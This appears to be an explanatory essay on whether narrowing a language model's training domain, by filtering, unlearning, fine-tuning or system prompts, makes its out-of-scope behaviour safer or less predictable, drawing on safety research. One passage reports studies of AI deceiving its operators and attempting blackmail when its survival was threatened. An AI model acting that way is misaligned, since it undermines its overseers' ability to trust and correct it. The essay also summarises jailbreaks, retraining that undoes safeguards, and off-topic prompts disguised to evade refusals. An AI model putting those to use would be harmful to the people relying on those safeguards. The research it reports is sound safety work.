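# Does Narrowing a Model's Training Domain Make Its Out-of-Scope Behavior Safer or Less Predictable?

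## Ways to narrow a model, and what it can do with an out-of-scope request

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The leading models will discuss almost any subject, but many organizations that offer one to the public want it to do much less. A bank, for example, wants its model to help customers with their accounts, not to write poems or give advice on explosives. Developers therefore narrow their models. A model's scope is the set of tasks and subjects its developers intend it to handle. An out-of-scope input is a request outside that set, whether or not the model could answer it.

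Users send models requests outside their intended scope. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping bots that give coding advice. Developers often narrow a model to make it safer, and whether they succeed depends on two easily confused questions: whether the model can do harm when it receives an out-of-scope request, and whether anyone can predict what it will do.

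### How a model acquires knowledge and learns to decline

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A network of simple numerical units processes billions or trillions of examples, predicting each next fragment, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units after a wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned facts, grammar and styles of argument from its data, but it hasn't been trained for a particular task. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions, since web pages contain both.

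Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also shape how chat assistants respond at this stage, partly with sample answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs people prefer and penalize the rest.

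Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that include requests paired with refusals. To build a model that would only judge whether a text was positive or negative in tone, Yunis and colleagues paired about 2,000 such requests with correct verdicts and about 2,000 other requests, such as summarizing a news article, with the sentence "I cannot answer that." They then tested the model on kinds of request that were in neither set, such as asking for a BLT sandwich recipe. Plain fine-tuning of this kind worked best when the rejected examples were diverse, because refusals learned from only a few kinds of request generalized less well to new ones.

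A model refuses, in the strict sense, when it declines a request because the request is forbidden or off-topic. It abstains when it declines a question because its answer would probably be wrong. Either can produce "I can't help with that," but refusing requires the model to recognize what the request is about, while abstaining requires some estimate of whether its answer would be right, usually with a threshold below which it doesn't answer.

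### Five things that go by the name of narrowing

Suppose a parent with a feverish child asks a company's tax assistant how much paracetamol to give. The company could have narrowed the model in any of five ways, and what the model can draw on to respond depends heavily on which one the company used.

The most drastic way is to train from scratch on one field. The company pretrains a model only on tax codes, court rulings and accounting manuals. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scasper (2023) calls this "passive" scoping and compares it to a whitelist, since the model learns the permitted subject and stays incapable of the rest. Such a model should know next to nothing about doses, though probably not quite nothing, because tax guidance on medical expenses mentions medicines. scasper warns that a model can probably learn to do bad things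 from data that looks benign, and that a model trained on such restricted data may not be clever enough for the work its developers wanted.

In data filtering, developers remove one subject from a broad body of text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from some 24,000 papers on the subject, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Their milder filter, in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a second program that checked their content and restored the harmless ones. The resulting models lacked much of the targeted knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered version on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous facts when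 the prompt supplied them. Similarly, a tax assistant trained on data with pharmacology removed would still have the concepts of a child and a fever, but it would lack the dose of a medicine unless someone pasted in the leaflet.

Unlearning tries to create the same gap after pretraining. Developers pretrain on everything and then change the model so that it no longer shows some of what it learned. It is doubtful how much of that knowledge is really removed. scasper collects evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying knowledge mostly intact, and that unlearning by fine-tuning has the same problem. Tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to bring the knowledge back, gives some indication of whether it was removed or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of retraining or fewer consistently undo existing protections added after pretraining,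 whereas their filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. An assistant that has unlearned pharmacology may therefore still have knowledge of drug doses even if it fails a test on them.

Fine-tuning a general model on one field produces what vendors call a specialist. For example, a company might train a model further on tax questions. The model gets better at tax and keeps most of what it knew about other subjects, such as pharmacology, because large pretrained models are highly resistant to forgetting. But it now tends to respond like a tax adviser, and it may not have been trained how to respond when a question isn't about tax.

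The easiest way to narrow a model is to leave it unchanged and instruct it to stick to one task. Developers put this instruction in a system prompt, which precedes every conversation, and may add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. The model keeps all its knowledge and may not comply. When Yunis and colleagues used only a system prompt, the model refused an average of 42% of unfamiliar off-topic requests in one group of trials and 28% in another.

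### Out of scope and out of distribution

People decide which requests are in scope for a model, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. An OOD input can therefore be in scope, and an out-of-scope input can resemble the training data.

The parent's question shows that an out-of-scope request isn't always OOD. For a general model instructed to discuss only tax, the question is out of scope but familiar, because the pretraining data contained many questions like it. For a model trained only on tax law, the same question is both out of scope and OOD. A request can also be in scope but OOD, such as a question about a new kind of tax that a parliament passed after training ended, because the training data contained nothing like it.

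Research on images has clearer examples. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) sorts unexpected images into five kinds, including objects the model never had a label for and familiar objects obscured by heavy blur or snow. A blurred dog is OOD, but recognizing dogs is still the model's job and a right answer exists. If the model can only choose between cat and dog, neither answer is right for a photo of a frog.

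*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mismatch in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The system's intended conditions included limits on distance, angle of approach and tilt. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in a published training set fell within those limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training. Had they kept those images, more than a third of the training data would have been out of scope, and such inputs would have been familiar to the model.

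Neither boundary separates the inputs a model gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It was unclear at which step the photographs had left the distribution, and at 80% accuracy the classifier still labeled most of them correctly. It also misclassified an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a frog. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is therefore at best a rough guide to errors, since a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones.

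OOD inputs are called near or far depending on how closely they resemble the training data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) gives the example of a system trained on requests to transfer money, for which a request to check a balance is near. A far input comes from another domain, as when a system for judging sentiment receives questions to sort by type. For images, *COOkeD* (2025) defines near inputs as having a new meaning but a familiar look, and far inputs as new in both. Near inputs are typically harder to detect, which is a concern for the tax company because "How much paracetamol can I claim?" and "How much paracetamol can I give?" differ by one word.

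The idea of being outside the training distribution is less clear for general models. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that their training collections are so large that it is difficult to define precisely what they left out. A company can describe its assistant's scope in a paragraph, but it usually cannot do the same for the model's training distribution.

### What can come back

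A language model has no natural silence. Unless its training or some added filter makes it stop, it will continue the text, whatever the text is about. The parent could receive any of these:

1. a refusal: the assistant handles only tax;
2. an admission of ignorance: it does not know the dose;
3. visible nonsense, such as broken or endlessly repeated words;
4. a fluent falsehood: a wrong dose in a confident sentence;
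5. a competent answer: the right dose.

A fluent but false answer is the dangerous one for this parent because nothing about it looks wrong. After a refusal, an admission of ignorance or nonsense, the parent loses a little time and goes to a pharmacist. Some developers make models produce nonsense on purpose. One method is circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen inputs and leaves its processing of other inputs unchanged. When Yunis and colleagues tested it, it made the model's output on rejected requests incoherent, and it did comparatively well where the rejected examples had little variety.

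The competent answer is harder to classify as safe or unsafe. It helps the parent, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to poison a relative. Even a correct answer can also get the company into trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a user asking for treatment advice from a clinical research platform's assistant, which is meant only for questions about configuration and documentation. Giving that advice could breach regulations or professional norms.

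Researchers disagree about how much such lapses matter. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) recommends ranking the possible lapses. For a medical assistant, advice on tax fraud calls for active protection, while a poem mostly wastes computing time. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view. They define operational safety as a model's ability to accept requests inside its assigned purpose and refuse those outside it, and they believe an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has already lost control. Their benchmark doesn't establish this, because counting lapses cannot show that an assistant that writes a stray poem will also help with a poisoning.

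How predictable a response is and how harmful it is are separate questions. Where developers have trained in a fixed refusal, they know its exact wording. They can look up the content of a competent answer in a dosing table. Nobody can predict the characters of a nonsense reply, but nobody needs to. The content of an admission of ignorance is predictable, but it is uncertain when the model will give one, because that depends on its estimate of its chances of answering correctly. The content of a fluent falsehood is the hardest to predict, because there is one correct range of doses and countless wrong ones. Even so, a model that invented a dose every time would be consistent, and its developers could plan around it. A model that refuses the question in one wording and makes up a number in the next is harder to plan around.

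### Two meanings of "safer"

"Safer" can therefore mean that a model is able to do less harm, or that people can better predict what it will do. Evaluators can measure the potential for harm by testing what the model could contribute to something bad, including after a determined person has tricked or retrained it. They can measure predictability by predicting how the model will respond to a wide range of requests, then counting how often they were right.

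Narrowing a model can reduce the harm people can do with it on purpose while making its behavior less predictable. Suppose developers replace a general assistant that reliably refuses questions about doses with a model trained only on tax law. The new model is of little use to a poisoner. But if nobody trained it to decline, it may respond to a parent's question about a dose with a refusal, gibberish or an invented dose, and the developers cannot predict which. An invented dose could also cause accidental harm, because the new model's training, unlike the old assistant's, did not cover the correct dose.

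The reverse trade-off makes a model's out-of-scope behavior more predictable but increases its potential for harm, and the gain in predictability may hold only for openly off-topic requests. Lei and colleagues used system prompts to turn open models into 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them plainly off-topic exam questions. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of these in English. When the researchers reworded the questions to look on-topic, it refused 29%. The much smaller Llama-3.1 (8B) refused 25% of the plain questions and under 2% of the disguised ones.

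There are four positions on which kind of model to build. Some people favor narrow models, arguing that nobody can misuse what a model never learned. Others argue that less training data leaves more of a model's behavior undetermined, so requests outside the data produce unexpected responses. A third group defends broad knowledge on the grounds that a model has to recognize a danger in order to refuse it. A fourth would keep a general model with all its knowledge and restrict it to one job through instructions, refusal training and filters.

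## The case for narrow models: what was never learned cannot be misused

The argument for narrow models is that people cannot extract bomb-making instructions from a model that never learned them. An assistant trained to refuse such requests usually still has the instructions stored in its weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts, and people keep finding ways to get them out. Some use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and others fine-tune the model. The AI researcher Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, wrote in 2023 that he had stopped keeping notes on jailbreak papers because there were too many. He also cited experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, or even on harmless data, undid a model's safety training.

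### Knowing only what the job requires

Casper proposes that advanced systems in high-stakes settings should know "what they need to know for the intended application and nothing more." He doesn't mean that every system should be tiny or do only one thing, since many jobs call for broad abilities. But an image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

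His main reason concerns failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers train refusals by thinking of a bad request and teaching the model to decline it. They can't do that for a misuse nobody has invented yet, or for a trojan, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. But if the model lacks the abilities such a failure would need, the failure can't happen, even if nobody predicted it. Developers still can't predict how the model will respond to a strange request, but its missing abilities limit how bad the response can be.

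Developers get the most of this benefit by training on a single field, because the model then also lacks dangerous knowledge that nobody thought to remove. Removing one named subject is less ambitious, and it requires developers to know beforehand that the subject is dangerous. Most of the evidence below comes from experiments of this second kind.

*Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (Marcus, 2025) includes a passage from cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's New York Times essay. In it, he cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators, attempted blackmail when its survival was threatened, or responded in a way that could have led to murder. He writes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the driving systems in Waymo's robotaxis "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower." *Chatbots are a waste of AI's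 real potential* (Marcus, 2025) adds that tools engineered for one problem are often more effective too.

Marcus is surely right that AlphaFold won't blackmail anyone. But AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and returns a structure, so it cannot write a threatening letter, whatever it learned. A language model trained only on tax law can still produce any sentence. His two examples are good evidence for building systems with a restricted kind of output, but much weaker evidence that restricting a language model's training data would make its behavior safe.

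In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) observes that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever hacked a website or broken out of its test environment on its own. He now attributes this to determinism: classical programs follow instructions consistently, whereas large language models work with probabilities and are sometimes bafflingly and unpredictably wrong. If he is right, a language model trained only on tax law would have the same defect, because it would still work with probabilities. Casper wants to limit what a model can do, but Marcus mostly wants a system people can rely on, and narrowing a language model's training data doesn't obviously provide one.

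Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tentatively offer further reasons in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, and researchers may find it easier to understand their inner workings or verify their behavior. Acting independently in the world also takes many skills, so a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control than one general system.

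### An experiment with a missing subject

Casper later helped lead *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether a language model could be trained without learning one dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific and instructive material. One model trained on the unfiltered data, while the others trained on filtered versions, with some text repeated to replace what was removed.

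The filter's first stage, a search for key terms, takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents. The search is crude, though, because many harmless pages mention pathogens. The team therefore added a second stage, a classifier that distinguishes worrying biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. They built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labeled documents. The search cleared more than 90% of documents, so the classifier had to process only the rest. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

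The strict filter, which did not use the classifier, removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The milder filter removed only 4.96% in the final phase, so the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. The team chose to risk removing too much rather than too little.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that other language models couldn't guess from the answers alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question.

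On that second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as the team had hoped, but models given circuit breaking after pretraining scored lower still. The general tests covered 53 academic subjects outside the relevant parts of biology, everyday physical common sense, reading comprehension and picking a sensible continuation of a story. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

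This is good evidence that developers can keep one subject out of a model with little loss in the others. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the filtering averted, because the unfiltered model also lacked expert knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they passed 50% on the original public test, which is barely better than always choosing the longest answer. A far more capable model might infer more of the missing subject from the biology that the filter leaves in, and the team lists experiments with larger models as future work.

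### How hard it is to put the subject back

Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer can't recall the copies. To simulate this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on text about the removed subject and tested them along the way. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens.

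A second result may matter more to ordinary companies. When the team trained the models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that downloads a protected model and fine-tunes it on its own tax documents could therefore remove some protections by accident, but that training couldn't restore a subject that had been filtered out.

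The filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions did rise surprisingly far in one case, when the researchers tampered directly with the models' internal activations. Scores on the version without visible options didn't rise. The researchers suspect that the tampering brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than any knowledge of biology.

The 300 million tokens of protection equal about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, which O'Brien and colleagues themselves call "not a very large amount." Someone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps of training could almost certainly run several thousand more for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the scarcity of suitable text will provide further protection. The developers of the biology test they used reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions,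 and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. But nobody has established how the effort of collecting such text relates to how well a model learns from it.

The result also applies only to capabilities that depend on precise knowledge. Casper had divided what developers might want to remove into facts, skills and tendencies such as dishonesty. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge.

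### When the prompt supplies the facts

A person who wants help from a filtered model can paste the missing text into the prompt. To test how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a nonexpert to answer from memory but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to use information in the prompt.

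This limits what filtering can do when an assistant has a web search tool, because the assistant can look up the missing facts itself. But the team points out that a person who can use the search tool can find the same passage without the model, so the model may add little. In 2023, Casper had already said it was "probably fine" for a narrowed model to find a fact in a text or draw an immediate conclusion from it, as long as the model couldn't do anything new in the forbidden field, even with the relevant papers in front of it.

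The 1,000 questions tested only the part he considered fine, because each answer was trivial to get from its abstract. It would be more worrying if a filtered model could combine several papers into advice that none of them contains. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could do that. If they could, filtering would protect against very little once they had access to a collection of papers.

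Adding circuit breaking helped here, because models with both protections often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. No combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. *Position* (2026), which argues that controlling what models can do should be a separate goal from aligning them with human values, recommends combining controls more generally. It sorts them into three layers: the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guards around the finished system. Each layer fails in characteristic ways when developers rely on it alone.

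The models' ability to use supplied facts also has an advantage. In a comment under Casper's post, RogerDearnaley suggested leaving sensitive information out of a model and providing it through a search system when an authorized user needs it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar suggestion for companies that keep their models' weights private. A vaccine researcher could get a model connected to a virology database, while an anonymous user would get the same model without it. The company would then control who gets the knowledge by controlling the database, without relying on the model to judge each user's intentions.

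None of this shows what a filtered assistant would say to someone who asked about the missing subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation, so they had never learned to refuse. The tests didn't allow refusals either, because they measured only which of several given answers a model ranked highest. A chance score means that the model didn't have the right answer. It doesn't show whether an assistant would say "I don't know" or confidently invent an answer, which would be the most dangerous outcome for the parent asking about paracetamol.

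O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text may affect a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks." They expect more accurate filters to reduce the problem, which seems reasonable where the cause is useful documents removed by mistake. But even a perfect filter would leave the model with no examples of how to respond when the missing subject comes up.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

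Besides filtering out dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology, on the theory that a model that had learned errors would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The method failed. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, probably because even wrong biology made the models familiar with the vocabulary and better at exploiting clues in the answers.

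In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked a collection of educational web pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of the text. Then they trained language models on what remained, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they inserted one reversed step, which adjusted the weights to make the model slightly worse at predicting a medical document. The documents for these steps came from the most medical part of the removed text.

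The researchers then trained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as a model trained without filtering. They compared their method with filtering alone and with filtering followed by an established unlearning technique.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
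|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The method's advantage grew with model size, while unlearning after pretraining showed no such growth. This is encouraging because protections that work only on small models are of little use. The damage stayed mostly within medicine. The method hardly changed how well the largest model predicted ordinary text, and it hurt that model's performance on biology questions about half as much as unlearning did.

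In absolute terms, the protection is weak. Every model eventually relearned medicine, and even the most resistant one needed only about 2 million tokens, or 0.010% of its pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this, and they don't claim that the trend will hold for models above a billion parameters or for truly hazardous subjects.

The two studies also appear to conflict. Filtering alone held out for about 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but for only 0.10 million in the largest models of *DETER*, about 3,000 times fewer. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specific factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted general medical prose, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and usual phrasing of medical papers, long before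 it knows many facts. The *DETER* models were also much smaller, and their developers had removed a whole profession's knowledge rather than one area of biology. The factor of 20 is therefore a fair comparison between methods within one experiment, but it would be a mistake to multiply it by the 300 million tokens from the other.

No one has measured an improvement in predictability from suppression. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the missing subject, so its behavior there emerges from training on everything else. Their reverse steps do provide a signal, but it only makes the actual medical text less likely and doesn't specify what should replace it. They tried six alternatives, several of which did specify a replacement, but the plain reverse step gave the best balance between resistance and general ability, so the best way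 to keep a model ignorant of a subject may be a poor way to teach it what to say instead.

### Whether a narrow skill needs broad data

The most practical objection to narrow models is that they may perform poorly even at the tasks they are trained for. Michaud and colleagues note that the best models at mathematics and coding also have extensive knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. This could be a coincidence of how companies build models, or a narrow skill could depend on simpler skills that narrow data doesn't teach.

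They tested the second possibility with a puzzle simple enough to control completely. Each input contained four switches and 64 other digits, all zeros or ones. Each switch had its own four positions among the digits. When only one switch was on, the network had to report whether that switch's four positions held an odd or an even number of ones. When all four were on, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions combined, which is much harder to learn directly because changing any one of the sixteen digits reverses the answer.

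The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one, and 27 of them learned the hard task within 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on the hard task alone, and none learned it. A likely explanation is that the successful networks solved the four easy problems in one layer and combined the results in the next, so they never had to process sixteen digits at once. The other 40 were trained only on the task they were meant to perform, so they had no easier tasks to build on.

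If tax advice works like this, a model trained only on tax documents might struggle with reasoning that a general model picks up from arithmetic lessons and ordinary arguments. The experiment proves that a narrow skill can depend on broad data, but not how often this happens. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also give self-driving cars as a counterexample, since these don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

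One way around the problem would be to train a general model and then cut away the parts the job doesn't need. The same researchers tried this on networks that had learned two separate hard tasks. They deleted the artificial neurons that mattered least to one task, hoping to erase the other. Often the tasks shared so many neurons that, even after the researchers deleted as many as they could without ruining performance on the first task, a little more training restored some of the network's ability to do the second. An extra stage of training that pushed whole groups of weights toward zero separated the tasks much better in these small networks. Without that stage, a model narrowed by cutting may keep some of what its developers meant to remove, and the argument that a model can't misuse what it never learned would not apply.

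Data filtering gives defenders of narrow training a better reply, because it removes one subject and keeps the material a model needs to learn the others. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of the documents, and the filtered models showed no overall loss of ability outside biology. The objection is therefore strong against training a tax model only on tax documents, but much weaker against removing weapons-related biology from a general model's training data.

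The reply is weaker for subjects that border on the missing one. In the largest *DETER* model that went through filtering alone, error on the researchers' scale rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and only 0.03 for general questions. Nobody had set out to remove biology. Casper asks that a model without knowledge of bioterrorism still be able to pass a high-school biology exam. Developers can probably meet that demand when the dangerous subject is small and well defined. It gets harder when the subject is as large as medicine, or when useful and dangerous work draw on the same facts.

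Keeping the stepping stones also carries a safety risk. A reader called aog objected under Casper's post that a model might learn to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons from ordinary textbooks on computer science and biology, with no single dangerous document for a filter to catch. *Position* also lists the combining of separately harmless abilities as an open problem. The puzzle experiment makes the worry more concrete, since networks that had already learned the parts picked up the whole task far more readily than networks that started with nothing. It doesn't show that the parts alone are enough, because every network that solved the hard task had also trained on examples of it. But a filtered model still knows general biology and chemistry, which probably makes the missing subject easier for it to learn than for a model trained only on tax law.

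## The case against: training on less leaves more behavior undetermined

The main objection to narrow training is that it leaves more of a model's behavior undetermined, even if, as Casper argues, it limits how much damage the model can do. Training corrects a model's outputs only on inputs like those in its data. Many different models would give the same outputs on those inputs and different ones elsewhere, and narrower data leaves more inputs on which they can differ.

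### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a program has to learn a rule that turns one number, x, into another. All its training examples have x between 0 and 1, and in each of them the answer equals x. At least two rules fit:

- f(x) = x, whatever x is;
- g(x) = x up to 1, and 1 for every larger x.

At x = 0.3, both rules give 0.3. At x = 2, f gives 2 and g gives 1, and at x = 10 they differ by 9. A million more examples between 0 and 1 wouldn't help the program choose between them. A test on fresh examples from that range wouldn't help either, because both rules would get a perfect score. One example at x = 2 would rule out one of them, but if the answer there were 2, the true rule could still follow x up to 2 and then stay flat.

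A tax model could face this choice, since some social insurance contributions rise with income only up to a ceiling. Worked examples that cover only low earners don't show whether there is a ceiling.

Any rule that fits a wide set of examples also fits a narrower set taken from it, so narrowing the training data never reduces the number of rules that fit. The practical effect is less certain, because training algorithms favor some of those rules over others. Some networks, for example, drift toward one constant answer on strange inputs, much as g does. Developers who understood these tendencies could predict a model's behavior well outside its training data.

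D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new examples from the training domain. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and a disease with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. But under the same equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second.

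D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair the procedure returned depended on the arbitrary value of D it started from. Epidemiologists address this with outside information, such as studies of how long patients carry a virus. This counts in favor of broad data, because facts from a neighboring subject can settle what the original data leaves open.

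### Training the same model more than once

Developers can check how much behavior their data leaves undetermined by training a model several times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a small language model, this way to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer," which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor."

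Newer models have the same problem. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. The runs' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the same collection, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest error rate on the other recordings.

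The researchers also measured how unequally each run treated different groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made the runs differ more on this measure. They differed less with 960 hours that included more varied recordings, though the seed still mattered. This suggests that variety helps more than volume, but a separate test of the two was inconclusive.

Some direct evidence also supports the premise that training settles a model's outputs where data is plentiful. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of language models trained from different seeds converge faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones.

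The weakest step in the argument is the inference that narrower data makes behavior less predictable. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested it in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training small language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit all the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Only the main-clause rule works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The researchers varied the number of sentence structures in the accompanying data and trained 50 models on each version.

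With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorized those structures and couldn't handle new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the correct rule. With roughly 5 to 20, accuracy on the test questions swung up and down during training, and models with different seeds ended up behaving differently. These were tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, so the numbers won't carry over to a commercial model. Still, the experiment shows that predictability needn't fall steadily as data narrows, since a very narrow model can fail consistently while a moderately narrow one is erratic.

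### Shortcuts that training never corrects

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. If the cue is always there, a model that relies on it makes no errors in training, so the algorithm has nothing to correct.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting the tube, although patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that measured this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. Their classifier reached 94% on images with drains and 77% on images without them.

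In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a shortcut in CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the data fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the end. This happened consistently across random seeds, so someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted the failure.

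The training levels varied in every respect except the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the character to find them anywhere. A little variety can therefore help a lot, but developers have to know which cue to vary.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found a similar shortcut in language models. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model family, on 21,606 statements of fact and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. Facts about which country a place is in used wording such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with." They then asked for the same facts, either in another type's pattern or in the original pattern with words replaced. The table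 shows the share of correct answers from the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording of the prompt | Pattern of the fact's own type | Pattern of another type |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words that fit the pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Replacing words with their opposites barely affected the answers, while switching to another type's pattern cut accuracy by more than half. The model relied heavily on the sentence's pattern rather than its meaning, though this reliance had limits. In Shaib and colleagues' most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in this experiment such nonsense usually didn't produce the expected answer.

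The task also encouraged the shortcut, because the researchers kept all their wording vague to avoid revealing the type of fact, which often left the pattern as the best clue to what they wanted. They report similar drops in GPT-4o and other finished models, but that evidence is weaker because they had sorted the patterns by whether a model already answered correctly with them. Any inconsistent model would therefore show some drop.

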